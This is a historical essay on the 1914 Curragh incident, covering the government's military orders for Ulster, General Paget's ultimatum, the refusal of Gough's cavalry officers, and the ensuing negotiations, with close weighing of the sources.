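The first five were reasonable worries for a government about to send soldiers into a tense province. The sixth meant war with the whole Volunteer force, and ministers discussed it with Paget while he was arranging guards for four depots. Asquith described the Downing Street conference as a confidential survey of the situation in Ireland, "actual and prospective", in which nobody altered the orders for the depots. That may well be true, but after discussing a civil war with ministers, Paget could easily have left with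 the impression that the government expected one.

When French came out, he complained to Wilson that ministers were scattering troops over Ulster "as though it were a Pontypool coal strike". French asked whether the General Staff had a plan for suppressing Ulster, and Wilson said it had none. Wilson again predicted refusals, and added that the army would have to mobilise first and that even then the result would be uncertain.

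Wilson dined that evening with Milner and Carson. He does not record telling them about the orders, but Cummins thinks only he could have given Carson the information he seemed to have in the Commons the next day. During a debate on a vote of censure, Carson accused ministers of turning soldiers into assassins. He then left to catch the boat to Belfast, saying he ought to be there. Ministers may have thought he was going to proclaim his provisional government.

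### Ships and officers, 19 March

Paget was back at the War Office on Thursday 19 March, this time with Seely, French and Ewart. Churchill seems to have joined them for part of the time. Paget worried that the troop movements would cause unrest, that employees of the Great Northern Railway would refuse to carry his men, and that many officers would refuse to take part in active operations against the Volunteers.

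Churchill dealt with the railway problem by providing ships. Between 1.57 and 2.32 that afternoon the Admiralty sent a series of orders. The 3rd Battle Squadron was to leave Arosa Bay, on the Spanish coast, for Lamlash. Its admiral was to land at Plymouth on the way and report in London. The light cruisers *Attentive* and *Pathfinder* were to go to Kingstown, the port outside Dublin, and then to Belfast Lough. The *Attentive* was to carry a company of the Bedfords to Carrickfergus. The *Pathfinder* was to help defend the castle there, using guns and searchlights if necessary, and her captain was to go to Belfast in civilian clothes to confer with Macready. A destroyer was to wait at Dublin in case Paget needed it. At nine in the evening the Admiralty ordered two more cruisers to Kingstown to carry 550 infantrymen to Dundalk. Eight more destroyers were to join the battleships at Lamlash on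 Monday 23 March. Once all the ships arrived, Paget would have had the support of seven battleships, four cruisers and nine destroyers.

Paget grew more excited at the talk of fleets and reinforcements. At one point he declared that he would lead his army to the Boyne, the river where William III defeated the Catholic James II in 1690, and French told him not to be "a bloody fool".

The conference then turned to the officers. Seely summarised the decision in a memorandum dated 20 March, which Asquith released in Hansard for 7 May 1914. Paget had "strongly urged" that the few officers with direct family connections in the disturbed part of Ulster should be allowed to stay behind, on leave or with troops who were not going, because serious trouble might permanently damage their private relations with their neighbours. French and Ewart agreed. Paget also wanted to be able to say that he would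 remove any other officer who hesitated to obey orders or threatened to resign. French preferred courts martial but accepted removal "for the present" after Ewart pointed out the technical difficulties and delay.

Paget understood the first concession slightly differently, as applying to officers "actually domiciled in Ulster", who could "disappear" and come back when everything was over without harm to their careers. He said "disappear" was the War Office's own word. Officers with relations in Ulster but homes elsewhere, whose position the December exception had left unclear, would probably have qualified under Seely's wording but not Paget's.

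The second decision mattered more. Seely's memorandum deals with officers who hesitated or threatened to resign, but it does not tell Paget to ask officers which of them would do so. Paget had asked for something he could say, though, and Seely gave it to him without specifying when or to whom he should say it. According to Hansard, on 31 March the government confirmed the option for officers domiciled in Ulster, but told the Commons that it had given no instructions "in this form" that unwilling officers should send in their resignations and be dismissed.

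When Paget left for Dublin by the night mail, the only paper he had received was the letter of 14 March. He had nothing in writing from the War Office about Dundalk, Newry or Holywood, the six contingencies, the reinforcements, or the terms on which officers could stay behind or would lose their commissions. Seely's memorandum is dated the next day. McKenna said that Paget had thought the question of the officers too simple to need a note. Lord Charles Beresford, a Conservative member and retired admiral, asked whether it was really simple for a general to ask officers if they would obey him. McKenna replied that the question was easy to remember.

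### What the government disclosed

On Sunday 22 March, after news of the resignations was out, Asquith told *The Times* that the troop movements were simply meant to give additional protection to arms and stores that raiders might attack. Seely told the Commons that the danger came from "evilly disposed persons" whom the Ulster leaders would disown. Neither mentioned an organised movement of the Volunteers under those leaders. When Chamberlain pressed him on this in April, Asquith replied that the government had contemplated only the protective moves but naturally had to allow for the possibility of their failure. He said he had not mentioned this in March because by then the moves had gone off peacefully.

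The government's first set of published documents was also incomplete. Ministers had promised to print everything material, but the White Paper of 25 March contained eight documents, while a second in late April contained fifty-five. The first omitted Paget's letter refusing to move troops. McKenna expressed regret and explained that the War Office had regarded the letter as superseded by Paget's visit, so it never came to Seely's attention. That is plausible for a single letter in a difficult week, but it cannot explain the other omissions, which included Paget's telegram of 17 March and his orders to Friend. Churchill did read two of the main naval orders to the Commons on 25 March, so the government had not tried to hide the whole fleet movement.

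Asquith refused to release the police reports, the instructions to Macready, or the full text of one of Paget's telegrams of 20 March. When a member asked for the reports, he answered "No, certainly not" (Hansard, 20 April 1914). Churchill gave the best defence of this secrecy on 28 April, when Chamberlain moved for an inquiry. He said that men who were arming 100,000 others to resist the Crown could hardly expect to be told what measures the Crown would take against them, and called the motion "a vote of censure by the criminal classes on the police". His argument justifies withholding plans and the names of informers, but it is a poor excuse for telling the public in March that there had been no wider plans. The Commons rejected the motion.

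### The charge of a plot

By 27 March Carson was blaming Churchill and Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, for what the Evening Post's *The Plot Against Ulster* (1914) reported as a far-reaching scheme. On 17 April the Ulster Unionist Council, the movement's governing body, issued a statement signed by Carson and Lord Londonderry. According to *The Red Hand in Ulster*, a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Council alleged that Paget had told his generals of a force of 25,000 men and a blockade of Ulster by land and sea. Under the alleged plan, the Belfast police would seize the Volunteers' arms, the Volunteers would attack the police, and the troops and the navy would then come in. Century Ireland's *Curragh Mutiny* quotes the Council as calling this "a wicked and damnable plot against Ulster".

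The statement drew on what officers had heard, and its account of large reinforcements agrees with what General Fergusson wrote down after Paget's conferences. It is therefore useful evidence of how Paget talked, but much weaker evidence of what ministers had ordered, because Paget was excitable and had nothing in writing to check himself against. He also denied telling his officers that the police had orders to seize the arms.

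McNeill made the fullest case for the plot in 1922, and several of his points are strong. Dundalk and Newry were not among the threatened depots, and both were in Nationalist country, where the Volunteers were unlikely to raid. Dundalk already had a brigade of artillery with eighteen guns. But guns need guarding, and the Dundalk artillery was on the list of contingencies, so the order for Dundalk has an innocent explanation. The order for Newry, the battalion's other destination, has no such obvious explanation. Both towns lay on the route from Dublin to Belfast, and anyone who expected to bring an army north would want to hold them.

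McNeill also pointed out that ministers stopped Paget from removing the ammunition at Omagh and Armagh but ordered the Dorsets to take some thirty tons of stores and ammunition out through the most strongly Orange part of Belfast. He thought ministers hoped for a riot. But if they wanted a clash in Belfast, it is strange that they moved the battalion out of the city and left a guard of at most fifty men. The move makes better sense as a precaution by ministers who feared that the Volunteers might take over Belfast and trap the troops inside. Even so, it shows that they were thinking of a threat much larger than a few thieves.

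The fleet is the hardest part to reconcile with the official explanation, because battleships could not protect a rifle store at Omagh, miles inland. Churchill said, in Hansard for 25 March 1914, that Lamlash was a usual place for exercises and was also close to Ireland in case of serious disorder. When Amery asked if he had hoped the precautions would lead to bloodshed, Churchill called the question a "hellish insinuation", and the Speaker made him withdraw the adjective. But the orders do not look like preparation for an attack on 21 March. The squadron was to travel "at ordinary speed", its admiral was to stop in London, and its destroyers were not due until two days after the troops had finished moving.

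Unionists could also cite a private remark by Churchill. In November 1913 he told Chamberlain that "a little red blood had to flow" before public opinion would wake up, according to Chamberlain's note of the talk, printed by the International Churchill Society (2015). The note is an opponent's record, and Chamberlain also came away thinking that Churchill genuinely wanted a settlement. Churchill privately favoured leaving Ulster out of Home Rule, which gave him little reason to conquer it.

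The best evidence against a plot to crush Ulster is that no one had drawn up a military plan for it. On the evening of 18 March, two days before the troops were due to move, French had to ask Wilson whether such a plan existed. This account comes from Wilson, who hated the government and would have been delighted to find a plan, so he is unlikely to have concealed one. Asquith also said that he knew of no orders to Aldershot, the main army base in England, or to any other headquarters in Great Britain about sending troops to Ireland. Ministers had promised Paget reinforcements, but there is no sign that they had prepared to send them.

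The orders provided 800 men for the depots and one more battalion for Dundalk and Newry, far too few to defeat the Volunteers. These numbers are less conclusive about the government's purpose than they look, because a government that wanted to be attacked might well send small detachments.

The instructions on firing also fit both theories. Paget told his generals that troops must not start any fighting and should take fire without returning it, in the hope of a parley. One infantry colonel told his officers this meant the Ulstermen would "have to shed the first blood", and called the idea of provoking Ulster "hellish". But Paget also said that troops who met obstruction should return to their barracks, which would have made a battle less likely.

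It is uncertain whether the depots were ever in danger. McNeill said that the reports of raids had no foundation. Cummins also doubts them, because the Volunteers had a large shipment of German rifles on the way and would have lost English sympathy by killing soldiers. The leaders therefore had good reasons not to raid a depot. But Wilson had advised the Volunteers' planners against seizing arms depots, so the police did not invent the idea, even if the danger in March was slight.

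### What historians have concluded

Sir James Fergusson, the son of the general who commanded the 5th Division, wrote the most detailed study, *The Curragh Incident*, using his father's papers and the royal archives. The Spectator's review, *Crisis at the Curragh* (1964), summarises his verdict that there probably was a plot, but that it was more likely meant to overawe the Volunteers into submission than to provoke a rebellion. By his account, it failed partly because Macready fell ill and partly because Paget gave his officers a choice that nobody had meant him to offer. The reviewer called the plan "reckless folly" and thought it incredible that Paget could have misunderstood all his orders, even if he misunderstood some.

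The reviewer accepted Fergusson's evidence that Asquith knew nothing of the plot, but this is hard to accept without qualification. Asquith had agreed on 11 March that a squadron could go to Lamlash, and he presided over the conference that confirmed the troop movements and considered what might follow. He may not have known of the detailed naval orders of 19 March, and he cancelled the squadron's movement when he learned of it on 21 March, but he had known enough to ask more questions than he did.

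Other historians are divided. Cummins concludes that the evidence is too thin to settle the question, and notes that the lack of written orders fits either view, since ministers might have avoided paper to hide a plot or because there was no plot. History Ireland's *Countdown to 2016* states that ministers considered action to crush Unionist resistance. A local history by Kildare Libraries holds that they intended only a low-key reinforcement, not a major movement. *The Royal Navy and the Curragh Incident* (Beckett and Jeffrey, 1989) gives the navy a central role in the crisis, which makes it difficult to treat the affair as a matter of a few hundred infantrymen and some rifle stores.

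Fergusson's view fits the orders best. It explains the battleships, the secrecy and the occupation of Newry, none of which was needed to guard the depots. It also explains the lack of a war plan, which a government intending to crush Ulster would have needed. Paget told his generals that the troops from England and Scotland would be for demonstration only, which also supports this view.

A show of force would work only if the Volunteers believed the army would fight. French, Wilson and Paget had all told ministers that many officers might not, and Seely responded by letting Paget threaten such officers with removal.

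## The ultimatum and the officers' answer, 20 and 21 March 1914

On Thursday 19 March, while Paget was still in London, Hubert Gough noticed that something was happening at the Curragh. Headquarters in Dublin had ordered extra ammunition for the troops, and Sir Charles Fergusson's wife sent word that she and her husband could not come to dinner because he was busy issuing orders for the division to move. In a letter that Cummins quotes, Gough asked his brother John, a brigadier-general on the staff at Aldershot, "What the devil is up?" Later that day Dublin summoned every general within reach to a conference with Paget on Friday morning.

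### Paget's morning conference

Paget met his commanders at half past nine on 20 March in his office in Parkgate Street, Dublin. According to O'Brien's *A Question of Duty* (2014), he came in smoking a cigar and forbade anyone to take notes. Fergusson and Gough were there with Friend, infantry brigadiers Rolt and Cuthbert, and Colonel Hill, who commanded the regimental depots in the north.

Historians therefore depend on what Paget, Fergusson and Gough wrote afterwards. Fergusson wrote his account soon after the meeting, and History Ireland considers it the most complete. Gough also wrote one at the time, but some of the livelier details come from memoirs he published forty years later. Paget wrote his on 2 April, after the Commons had been asking about the conference for more than a week.

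Cummins finds that Fergusson and Gough agree on every essential point, including that Paget opened incoherently. Paget said that the situation might look theatrical but was very serious. Active operations against Ulster were about to begin, and the whole place "would be in a blaze by Saturday". He said he would have a force large enough to convince Ulster that resistance was futile. Troops must not fire first, but once the army had started it must go through to the "bitter end".

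He then passed on the two decisions he had brought from London. Officers who lived in Ulster could "disappear". Any other officer who was unwilling to serve would be dismissed and could not resign instead. The brigadiers were to put these alternatives to their officers and report by evening how many would not do their duty. Any general who would not take part was to stay away from a second conference that afternoon.

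Gough asked whether all Irish officers could have the exemption. He had friends in Ulster but no home there. The Irish Times' *Remembering the Curragh Mutiny, March 1914* quotes his later description of himself as "Irish by blood and upbringing". Paget told him he could not claim the exemption and warned him to expect no mercy from his "old friend at the War Office", meaning French. Gough resented being the only man in the room who was threatened. Outside, Fergusson urged the others to hold the army together, and Rolt and Cuthbert agreed. Gough said he would not go.

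### The ministers' version

Ministers gave the Commons a milder account, which came from Paget. According to Hansard, McKenna said on 1 April that Paget had asked the generals only whether they were ready "to put their duty before all other considerations", and had not meant them to ask their subordinates any such question. In this account, Paget told the generals to find out how many officers would claim the Ulster exemption, and mentioned dismissal only when someone asked whether other officers could resign.

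| Point | Fergusson and Gough | Paget, as ministers reported him |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the moves | Active operations were about to begin | Precautions, which the army might have to support |
| The "blaze" | All Ulster, by Saturday | Possible, and certain in the press |
| Choice for the generals | Take part, or stay away from the second conference | Say whether they put duty first |
| Choice for other officers | Serve or face dismissal, with an answer by evening | None, except for those with homes in Ulster |

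The remark about the press comes from Seely's speech in Hansard for 25 March 1914. Two days earlier, Bonar Law had read the Commons a letter, reported in Papers Past, that quoted Paget as expecting the country to be ablaze by Saturday. Seely asked Paget whether the letter was accurate, and Paget said it "certainly" was not, although he accepted parts of it.

Paget's written statement of 2 April is closer to what his generals remembered. McNeill quotes him as saying he had expected that "the country would be ablaze" by the next day, and that the army might have to fight organised bodies of Volunteers under their leaders. Paget still denied that he had meant the question to be passed further down the chain of command. But according to Papers Past's *The Irish Situation* (1914), he admitted that it was "a natural step to infer" that officers were to face some kind of alternative, and he accepted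 responsibility for the misunderstanding.

Paget's denial is hard to believe. Fergusson, who was determined to obey, drafted a written order to his unit commanders before he left Dublin that day. He told them that the War Office had authorised the message, that any officer not prepared to do "his duty as ordered" should say so at once, and that the army would dismiss him. Rolt and Cuthbert passed the same choice to their battalions, and Gough to his regiments. These commanders had talked as they left the room, so they could all have made the same mistake. But Paget heard that afternoon what Gough had done, and argued with the officers about their answer. In his telegrams to London he reported the results without suggesting that anyone had asked the question in error. Even on McKenna's version, the brigadiers had to count the officers with Ulster homes, and they could hardly do that without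 telling them about the operations.

In Hansard's *Movements of Troops Ulster*, a member asked Asquith to obtain reports from Gough and the other officers on who had given them the idea of active operations, and in what words. Asquith could have compared their accounts with Paget's memory, but he replied that further inquiries would serve no good purpose.

### Two hours to decide

Gough telegraphed his brother that he was choosing to leave the army, and asked, "Do you think I am right?" He then walked to Marlborough Barracks in Dublin, the quarters of the 5th Lancers, and put Paget's alternatives to Lieutenant-Colonel Parker and the officers he could find. He told them that every man must decide for himself, and O'Brien writes that Gough gave them two hours. Seventeen officers, including Parker, chose dismissal.

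When Paget heard of it, he went to see Parker, told him to think again, and suggested that Parker's officers might go to Ulster and "chuck it in when the fighting began". Parker answered, "That would be deserting our men!" Paget had recommended the worst form of refusal, since an officer who was going to refuse did less harm by saying so in barracks, while the army could still replace him.

Refusing at once was also much safer for an officer than refusing later. Second Lieutenant W. Scott-Watson told his father, in a letter that O'Brien prints, that an officer who let the chance go by and wanted to leave later would face "a court-martial, with a possibility of being shot". He called the offer "the most diabolically ingenious thing". Normally an officer with doubts could wait, since the order he feared might never come. Paget had made waiting dangerous, which gave such officers a strong reason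 to refuse that day.

Friend tried to give Gough a way out by suggesting that the army would only be keeping order. Gough disagreed, because the operation might turn into civil war at any time, and Friend told him to send in a letter of resignation. Gough reached the Curragh at half past three. He assembled the rest of his officers in Ponsonby Barracks, gave them the same choice and asked for their answers by half past five.

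Paget had meanwhile held his second conference, at two o'clock, with Friend, Fergusson and Major-General Pulteney, who commanded the 6th Division in the south. According to the account Fergusson wrote afterwards, Gough's cavalry was to seize the crossings of the Boyne if trouble broke out, and the 5th Division was to follow and hold them. The 6th Division would move up to Dublin and the Curragh, and the 1st Division would come from Aldershot. Three battalions from Scotland would land in the north and form a ring round Belfast at Larne, Ballymena, Lisburn, Holywood and Bangor, where a naval brigade would also come ashore.

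Paget explained that the afternoon's plan was a precaution in case the Ulstermen got out of hand and attacked the police. Gough did not hear this, because Paget had told unwilling generals to stay away. He and his officers were answering the morning's speech, which had presented operations as about to begin. The afternoon's plan might not have reassured him much, since it had his brigade leading an advance on Ulster. Paget left the second conference out of his statement of 2 April. When a member asked why, Asquith said only that he believed Paget had kept no notes (Hansard, 27 April 1914).

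### Gough's written reply

Lieutenant-Colonel Hogg of the 4th Hussars described the discussion among Gough's officers in a private telegram to Churchill, who had once served in the regiment and read the telegram to the Commons on 21 April (Hansard). According to Hogg, an "enormous majority" were at first ready to accept dismissal, but the officers later adopted a proposal to ask the authorities what they would actually have to do. Hogg thought that the brigade "can be saved" with tactful handling, but that nearly all its officers would go if the army demanded unconditional service from the outset. He sent the telegram with Gough's knowledge, and Churchill did not reply.

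Gough's letter to Paget that evening followed the second proposal. He reported his officers' unanimous opinion that they needed more information before making, at such short notice, decisions that affected their whole future. They wanted clear definitions of "duty as ordered" and "active operations". If the duty was to maintain order and preserve property, all of them, including Gough, would carry it out. If it involved "the initiation of active military operations against Ulster", sixty of them would "respectfully, and under protest, prefer to be dismissed".

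The officers had not refused an order, because Paget had not given them one. He had offered two alternatives, and they told him which they would take if the first meant what they feared. Still, they had acted together rather than making sixty private decisions. They had agreed on a common position, their brigadier had submitted it with the number of officers who held it, and they had made their service depend on how their superiors defined the task.

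The meaning of the officers' answer depended mainly on the word "initiation". Gough's officers were willing to guard the depots, and presumably to fight anyone who attacked one. But if Carson had proclaimed his provisional government and the Cabinet had sent troops to remove it from Belfast, ministers would have called that restoring order and most Unionists an attack on Ulster. This was a likely way for a conflict to begin, and Gough's letter did not make clear what the brigade would do.

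Seely told the Commons on 25 March that Gough had said he would have gone to Belfast "without question" if he had simply been ordered to. That is hard to reconcile with Gough's reply to Friend on 20 March, when he would not accept that the operation was a matter of law and order. By the time Gough spoke to the War Office, both sides wanted to treat the affair as a misunderstanding, so the earlier remark is probably the better guide to his mood on 20 March. Hogg's telegram suggests that the mood had already softened by that evening.

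The officers' offer to keep order and protect property did not reach London that night. At seven o'clock the War Office received Paget's telegram about the 5th Lancers, in which he added that he feared the same of the 16th and that "men will refuse to move". A second telegram, at 11.35, reported that the brigadier and fifty-seven officers would "prefer to accept dismissal if ordered north". Because Paget had left out the offer, officers who had agreed to go north on certain conditions seemed to be refusing to go at all. Seely said that he had understood them to be defying a lawful order. When Bonar Law asked whether Paget had telegraphed the letter, Seely answered that he did not see how Paget could have done so, though one more sentence would have conveyed its main point.

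Just before midnight the War Office authorised Paget to suspend senior officers and told him to refuse every resignation. Gough, Parker and Lieutenant-Colonel MacEwen of the 16th Lancers were to leave for London by the first possible boat, and their replacements were already on the way. Paget had not yet reported anything definite about MacEwen. In Hansard's *General Sir Arthur Paget*, McKenna defended MacEwen's removal by arguing that fifty-seven officers were too many to have come from the 5th Lancers alone. Bonar Law admitted that the guess had been right, but objected that the War Office had relieved a colonel of his command on a guess.

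Paget never replied to Gough's letter. According to Hansard, Asquith explained on 21 April that the officers had been summoned to London before Paget had time to deal with it, and that Paget thought the matter had passed out of his hands. Leo Amery pointed out that Paget must have had the letter before he sent his second telegram, because he had telegraphed the number of officers. Another member asked whether a general was entitled to give assurances about what the government would do. That is a better defence of Paget, but it covers only half the request, since Gough had also asked what Paget meant by his own words, which Paget could have explained.

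### How many officers refused

These figures come from Gough's letter. He gave no total for the brigade staff, so the total of two officers on duty is an assumption.

| Unit | On duty | Preferred dismissal | Claimed an Ulster home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade staff | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4th Hussars | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| 5th Lancers | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| 16th Lancers | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 3rd Brigade, Royal Horse Artillery | 13 | 6 | 2 |
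| 4th Field Troop, Royal Engineers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd Signal Troop, Royal Engineers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **72** | **60** | **5** |

Sixty officers out of seventy-two is 83 per cent. Gough listed the five with Ulster homes "in addition", and it is not certain whether the seventy-two already included them. He appears to have included them, because the Hussars' seventeen refusals and two officers with Ulster homes add up to the regiment's nineteen, and Paget telegraphed on Saturday that all the Hussars' officers on duty were implicated. In that case only seven officers in the brigade were ready to serve without conditions, two in the 5th Lancers and five in the horse artillery. If the five were extra, twelve were ready to do so.

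Most of the other totals that writers give can be traced to these figures or to Paget's telegram. Leaving out the staff gives fifty-eight refusals among seventy officers. agendaNi's *The Curragh mutiny* also gives fifty-eight, but by adding Gough to the telegram's fifty-seven officers. Paget's staff may have taken the fifty-eight in the units and wrongly assumed that Gough was one of them, which would explain why the telegram is two short. History Ireland gives the telegram's fifty-seven out of the seventy. The historian Conor Mulvagh's *The Curragh Crisis, March 1914* gives sixty of seventy, counting the staff among the refusals but not in the total. A count of sixty-one adds Gough to the sixty, assuming he was not one of the two staff officers. Amery told the Commons that the brigade had sixty-five officers, perhaps because he added the five with Ulster homes to the sixty. Early newspaper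 reports gave up to a hundred resignations, as in Century Ireland's *Mutiny in The Curragh!*.

The brigade was less united than it looks from these totals. In the three cavalry regiments, fifty of fifty-five officers preferred dismissal. In the horse artillery only six of thirteen did, although the gunners had the same brigadier, faced the same choice and sat in the same room as the Hussars and the 16th Lancers.

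### Fergusson and the 5th Division

On Friday the infantry was not much happier than the cavalry. In one line regiment the colonel allowed thirty minutes for a decision, and every officer objected to going. McNeill quotes a letter saying that "nine or ten" refused under any conditions, which would be a minority of a battalion's officers, whereas O'Brien gives "nine out of ten". On either figure, the government would have lost officers well outside Gough's brigade if Friday's answers had stood.

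Fergusson spent Saturday changing those answers. He first told Rolt, who was himself wavering, to hold his units together. He then spoke to the officers and men of the 2nd Suffolks and the 2nd Manchesters at the Curragh, where he found strong feeling and resentment. Next he visited the artillery at Kildare and Newbridge, where Cummins describes painful scenes but less resentment, and then Dublin, where he persuaded the East Surreys and the 13th Infantry Brigade not to resign. He also tried to persuade Gough to change his mind. A witness thought Gough looked uncertain, but Gough said he had gone too far to turn back. Fergusson then had to give him and the two colonels the order to report to London.

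He made much the same argument to each unit, in varying words. He said that a soldier's first duty was to obey the King and the constitutional authorities, and that an officer had to put his duty to his men before his own feelings, because his juniors would follow his example. Without a disciplined army, he argued, the country would be at the mercy of the mob, and the monarchy and the Empire might fall. He repeated that no one intended any aggressive action. He had Unionist sympathies and told his officers so, which made it harder for them to dismiss his argument as the government's case.

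His most effective argument was that officers who refused a duty because of their sympathies could not expect their men to act against strikers. The army sent soldiers to keep order during industrial disputes, and many of the men came from the same kind of families as the strikers. Scott-Watson, whose sympathies were "absolutely with Ulster", had already given his father the same reason for staying. He wrote that seven officers in his brigade had decided to refuse. That is far too few for Gough's brigade, so he probably meant a brigade of artillery.

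Gough's officers had offered to keep order in Ulster, and they could answer that soldiers on strike duty do the same and do not make war on the strikers. But Fergusson could have replied that the strikers might disagree. A private whose brother was on a picket line could say that the owners had started the trouble and that the troops were there to crush a just cause. If officers could decide for themselves when the government had stopped keeping order and started a war, it was hard to explain why privates could not.

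Fergusson also used the King's name. At the second conference he had asked Paget whether the orders came from George V, and Paget said that he would not have accepted them without the King's sanction. Fergusson passed this on to his units, but the King had not known about the War Office's orders to Paget. Cummins notes that they technically had royal sanction because the government had issued them, but a subaltern who heard that the King wished him to go would have understood something quite different. Cummins thinks that most of those who stayed did so out of loyalty to the King. If so, the government kept most of a division partly because Fergusson had, in good faith, misinformed its officers.

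By Saturday evening Fergusson could report that the division was ready for duty, apart from a few officers with Ulster homes and one or two waverers. In The Spectator, a reviewer of his son's book put the number who stayed at 280.

### Paget at the Curragh

On Saturday morning Paget also went to the Curragh to appeal to the cavalry officers in person. Gough and others who heard his speech described him as close to hysteria, though most of them had reason to dislike him. He asked the officers to trust him and said that he had no intention of making war on Ulster. He said the moves were mostly directed against "Hibernians", probably meaning the Ancient Order of Hibernians, a Catholic Nationalist society, and that the hills around Dundalk were full of them. If the Volunteers fired, his troops would lie down while he and his generals walked forward to negotiate. The cavalry would only have to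 scout, and need not fire a shot. But he expected it to hold the line of the Boyne while 25,000 men came over from England.

Paget then threatened the officers. He said he expected only a few "religious fanatics" to accept dismissal, and that officers who wanted to "indulge in the luxury of sentiment" would suffer for it. He threatened to court-martial the senior ones. He told them they were disobeying their sovereign, and asked whether they thought he would take such orders from "those dirty swine of politicians". Finally he told Gough again to expect no mercy, and Gough said he had not asked for any.

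On Saturday evening Paget telegraphed that Hogg had withdrawn his resignation, although Cummins writes that nobody withdrew one. McKenna told the Commons (Hansard, 6 April 1914) that the speech had cleared up the misapprehensions of the 4th Hussars but not those of the 5th and 16th Lancers. At his own request, Hogg still went to the War Office with Gough and the other two colonels to share whatever punishment they received.

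The speech could have both effects because, though confused, it answered Gough's letter: Paget had said that there would be no war on Ulster. Hogg had been looking for a way back since Friday and could take that as the definition his officers had asked for. Parker had less reason to trust Paget, having heard him suggest on Friday that officers might desert their men in Ulster. Paget and Fergusson both invoked the King that Saturday, but this did not persuade the Lancers, so it cannot have been enough by itself to hold the infantry.

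### Why the answers differed

Some units went to Ulster without argument. The Bedfords and the Dorsets appear to have moved on the Friday without anyone asking their officers whether they were willing. The Duke of Cornwall's Light Infantry heard about the choice, but its leading companies were already on their way to Dundalk and Newry, and Cummins reports that the phrase "active operations" did not alarm Colonel Turner's officers and that none resigned. Even the Curragh sent troops to Ulster that weekend. Asquith told the Commons that a section of engineers from the camp and a section of signallers from Carlow, two officers and fifty men in all, went to Holywood on 21 March for technical work.

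The Spectator's reviewer concluded that Gough and his officers would also have obeyed a straight order to march north. That is probably right, but it does not follow that they would have attacked the Volunteers. The units that did go north are weak evidence of this, because none of them had to fight. They guarded stores and buildings, which Gough's officers had also offered to do.

The King's Own Scottish Borderers in Dublin provide the best evidence that the form of the question mattered. They had previously served at Holywood and, according to Cummins, were not unwilling to fight Orangemen. Ten of their officers still chose dismissal, more out of anger at the sudden ultimatum than objection to the task, but Fergusson talked all ten out of it. The government later forbade commanders to ask officers whether they would obey hypothetical orders.

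It is much harder to say how many of the sixty in Gough's brigade were like the ten Borderers, because Gough's and Fergusson's officers faced circumstances that differed in too many ways. Gough's officers had two hours to decide and knew that their brigadier was leaving. Most of Fergusson's had a night to think, and then heard from a general who was staying that no one planned an attack. The two groups also came from different arms, and cavalry officers were more likely to have the private money that made dismissal bearable. The horse artillery offers the closest comparison, since its officers had Gough's example and deadline but still divided almost evenly. This suggests that the brigadier's influence alone did not produce the near-unanimity of the three regiments, where officers also had to live with the opinion of their own mess.

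Nobody put the choice to the soldiers in the ranks. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, confirmed on 31 March that the permission to "disappear" did not extend to non-commissioned officers and men (Hansard). A member asked why not, and Hansard records no answer. A private could not resign, and Paget had not offered him the option of dismissal, so he could refuse only by disobeying. McNeill argued that the men sympathised with Ulster as strongly as their officers did, and cited Paget's telegram saying he feared they would not move. But Paget sent it in alarm after a quarrel with a colonel, and no one had consulted the men. The troops who were ordered north that weekend obeyed.

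## From refusal to written guarantee, 21 to 23 March 1914

The War Office was preparing to punish the cavalry officers on Friday night, but by Monday evening it had given them a written promise. Lord Midleton, a former war minister, complained in the Lords on 25 March 1914 (Hansard) that ministers had been "talking of courts-martial and punishments" on Friday and that by Monday it had all turned into apologies.

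Most of what is known about the bargaining comes from Wilson's diary, Gough's memoirs and Seely's explanation to the Commons two days later. These accounts agree on the order of events but differ over who asked for what.

### Wilson drafts the army's terms

Gough's brother John met Wilson on Friday night and said he was going to resign in sympathy. Wilson told him to wait. Cummins recounts that by half past nine on Saturday morning Wilson was in Bonar Law's office, where the two men agreed they must back Hubert Gough. Wilson then went to the War Office and told French that the General Staff, the army's planning branch, would break away next. He urged French to get the Prime Minister to placate the officers at once.

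French took this to Seely, who was inclined to act quickly and to use courts martial, but who also asked what terms the army would accept. French had Wilson, who had just been conferring with the leader of the opposition, write down the army's terms. Wilson asked for the reinstatement of Gough and his officers, and for a government promise "not to employ the army to coerce Ulster to accept the Home Rule Bill". French carried the paper to Seely and soon brought it back. Wilson gathered that it "was not popular with Asquith and his crowd".

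At seven that evening Wilson put the case to Seely himself. Seely began by thanking him for his conduct over the past two years, given his sympathy with Ulster, which suggests he had no idea what Wilson had been doing. Wilson warned him that without reinstatement the General Staff and the regiments would lose their officers, and Britain would face a hostile Europe without an army. Seely "remained untouched". Wilson went back to Bonar Law and wrote in his diary that he was determined to resign but could not "think of a good way of doing it", and he never found one.

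Cummins does not record that Wilson had asked the General Staff what it would do. Sir Douglas Haig's warning deserved more weight. Haig commanded at Aldershot, and John Gough, who was ready to resign, was on his staff. On Monday Haig came to London to encourage Hubert Gough, and that afternoon he told French that every officer at Aldershot might resign if the army punished Gough. Similar forecasts soon spread beyond the regular army. *Ulster and Amry Officers* (1914; the misprint is in the original), in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion, reported a letter from Lord Esher, a former president of the body that ran London's part-time soldiers. Esher expected half of them, officers and men, to resign as soon as the first detachment left Aldershot for Ireland. Ministers could not check any of these predictions without asking officers what they would do, and Paget had just set off the crisis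 by asking.

### The King and the Prime Minister

George V learned of the crisis from the newspapers on Saturday, the same day that Paget and Fergusson were telling officers he had approved the orders. He had sharp words with Seely. After Lord Roberts, the retired field marshal, told him that the crisis would ruin the army, the King sent for French and warned him that without great care there would be "no army left". He also wrote to Asquith to complain about the free use of his name.

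According to Hansard for 25 March 1914, Seely assured the Commons that the King had taken "no initiative of any kind". When the Liberal member Josiah Wedgwood asked what initiative meant, Seely said he was using the word in its broadest sense. Wedgwood asked again, and Seely said he had nothing to add. The assurance is true if it means that the King proposed no terms, but in the broadest sense it is difficult to reconcile with the King's warning to French and his letter to Asquith.

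Once Seely had briefed him, Asquith decided that keeping the army together mattered more than the legal position. He was annoyed that anyone had questioned officers about hypothetical orders, and told Seely that the army should simply have given them their orders. He wanted a settlement before the Commons met on Monday 23 March. This strengthened Gough's bargaining position, because only the government now had a deadline.

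On Sunday Asquith also gave *The Times* the reassuring statement about protecting stores. In it he denied that the government would arrest the Ulster leaders or hold an inquisition into what officers would do if asked to take up arms against Ulster. Bonar Law replied in the Commons that these very questions had caused the resignations.

### What Gough told Ewart

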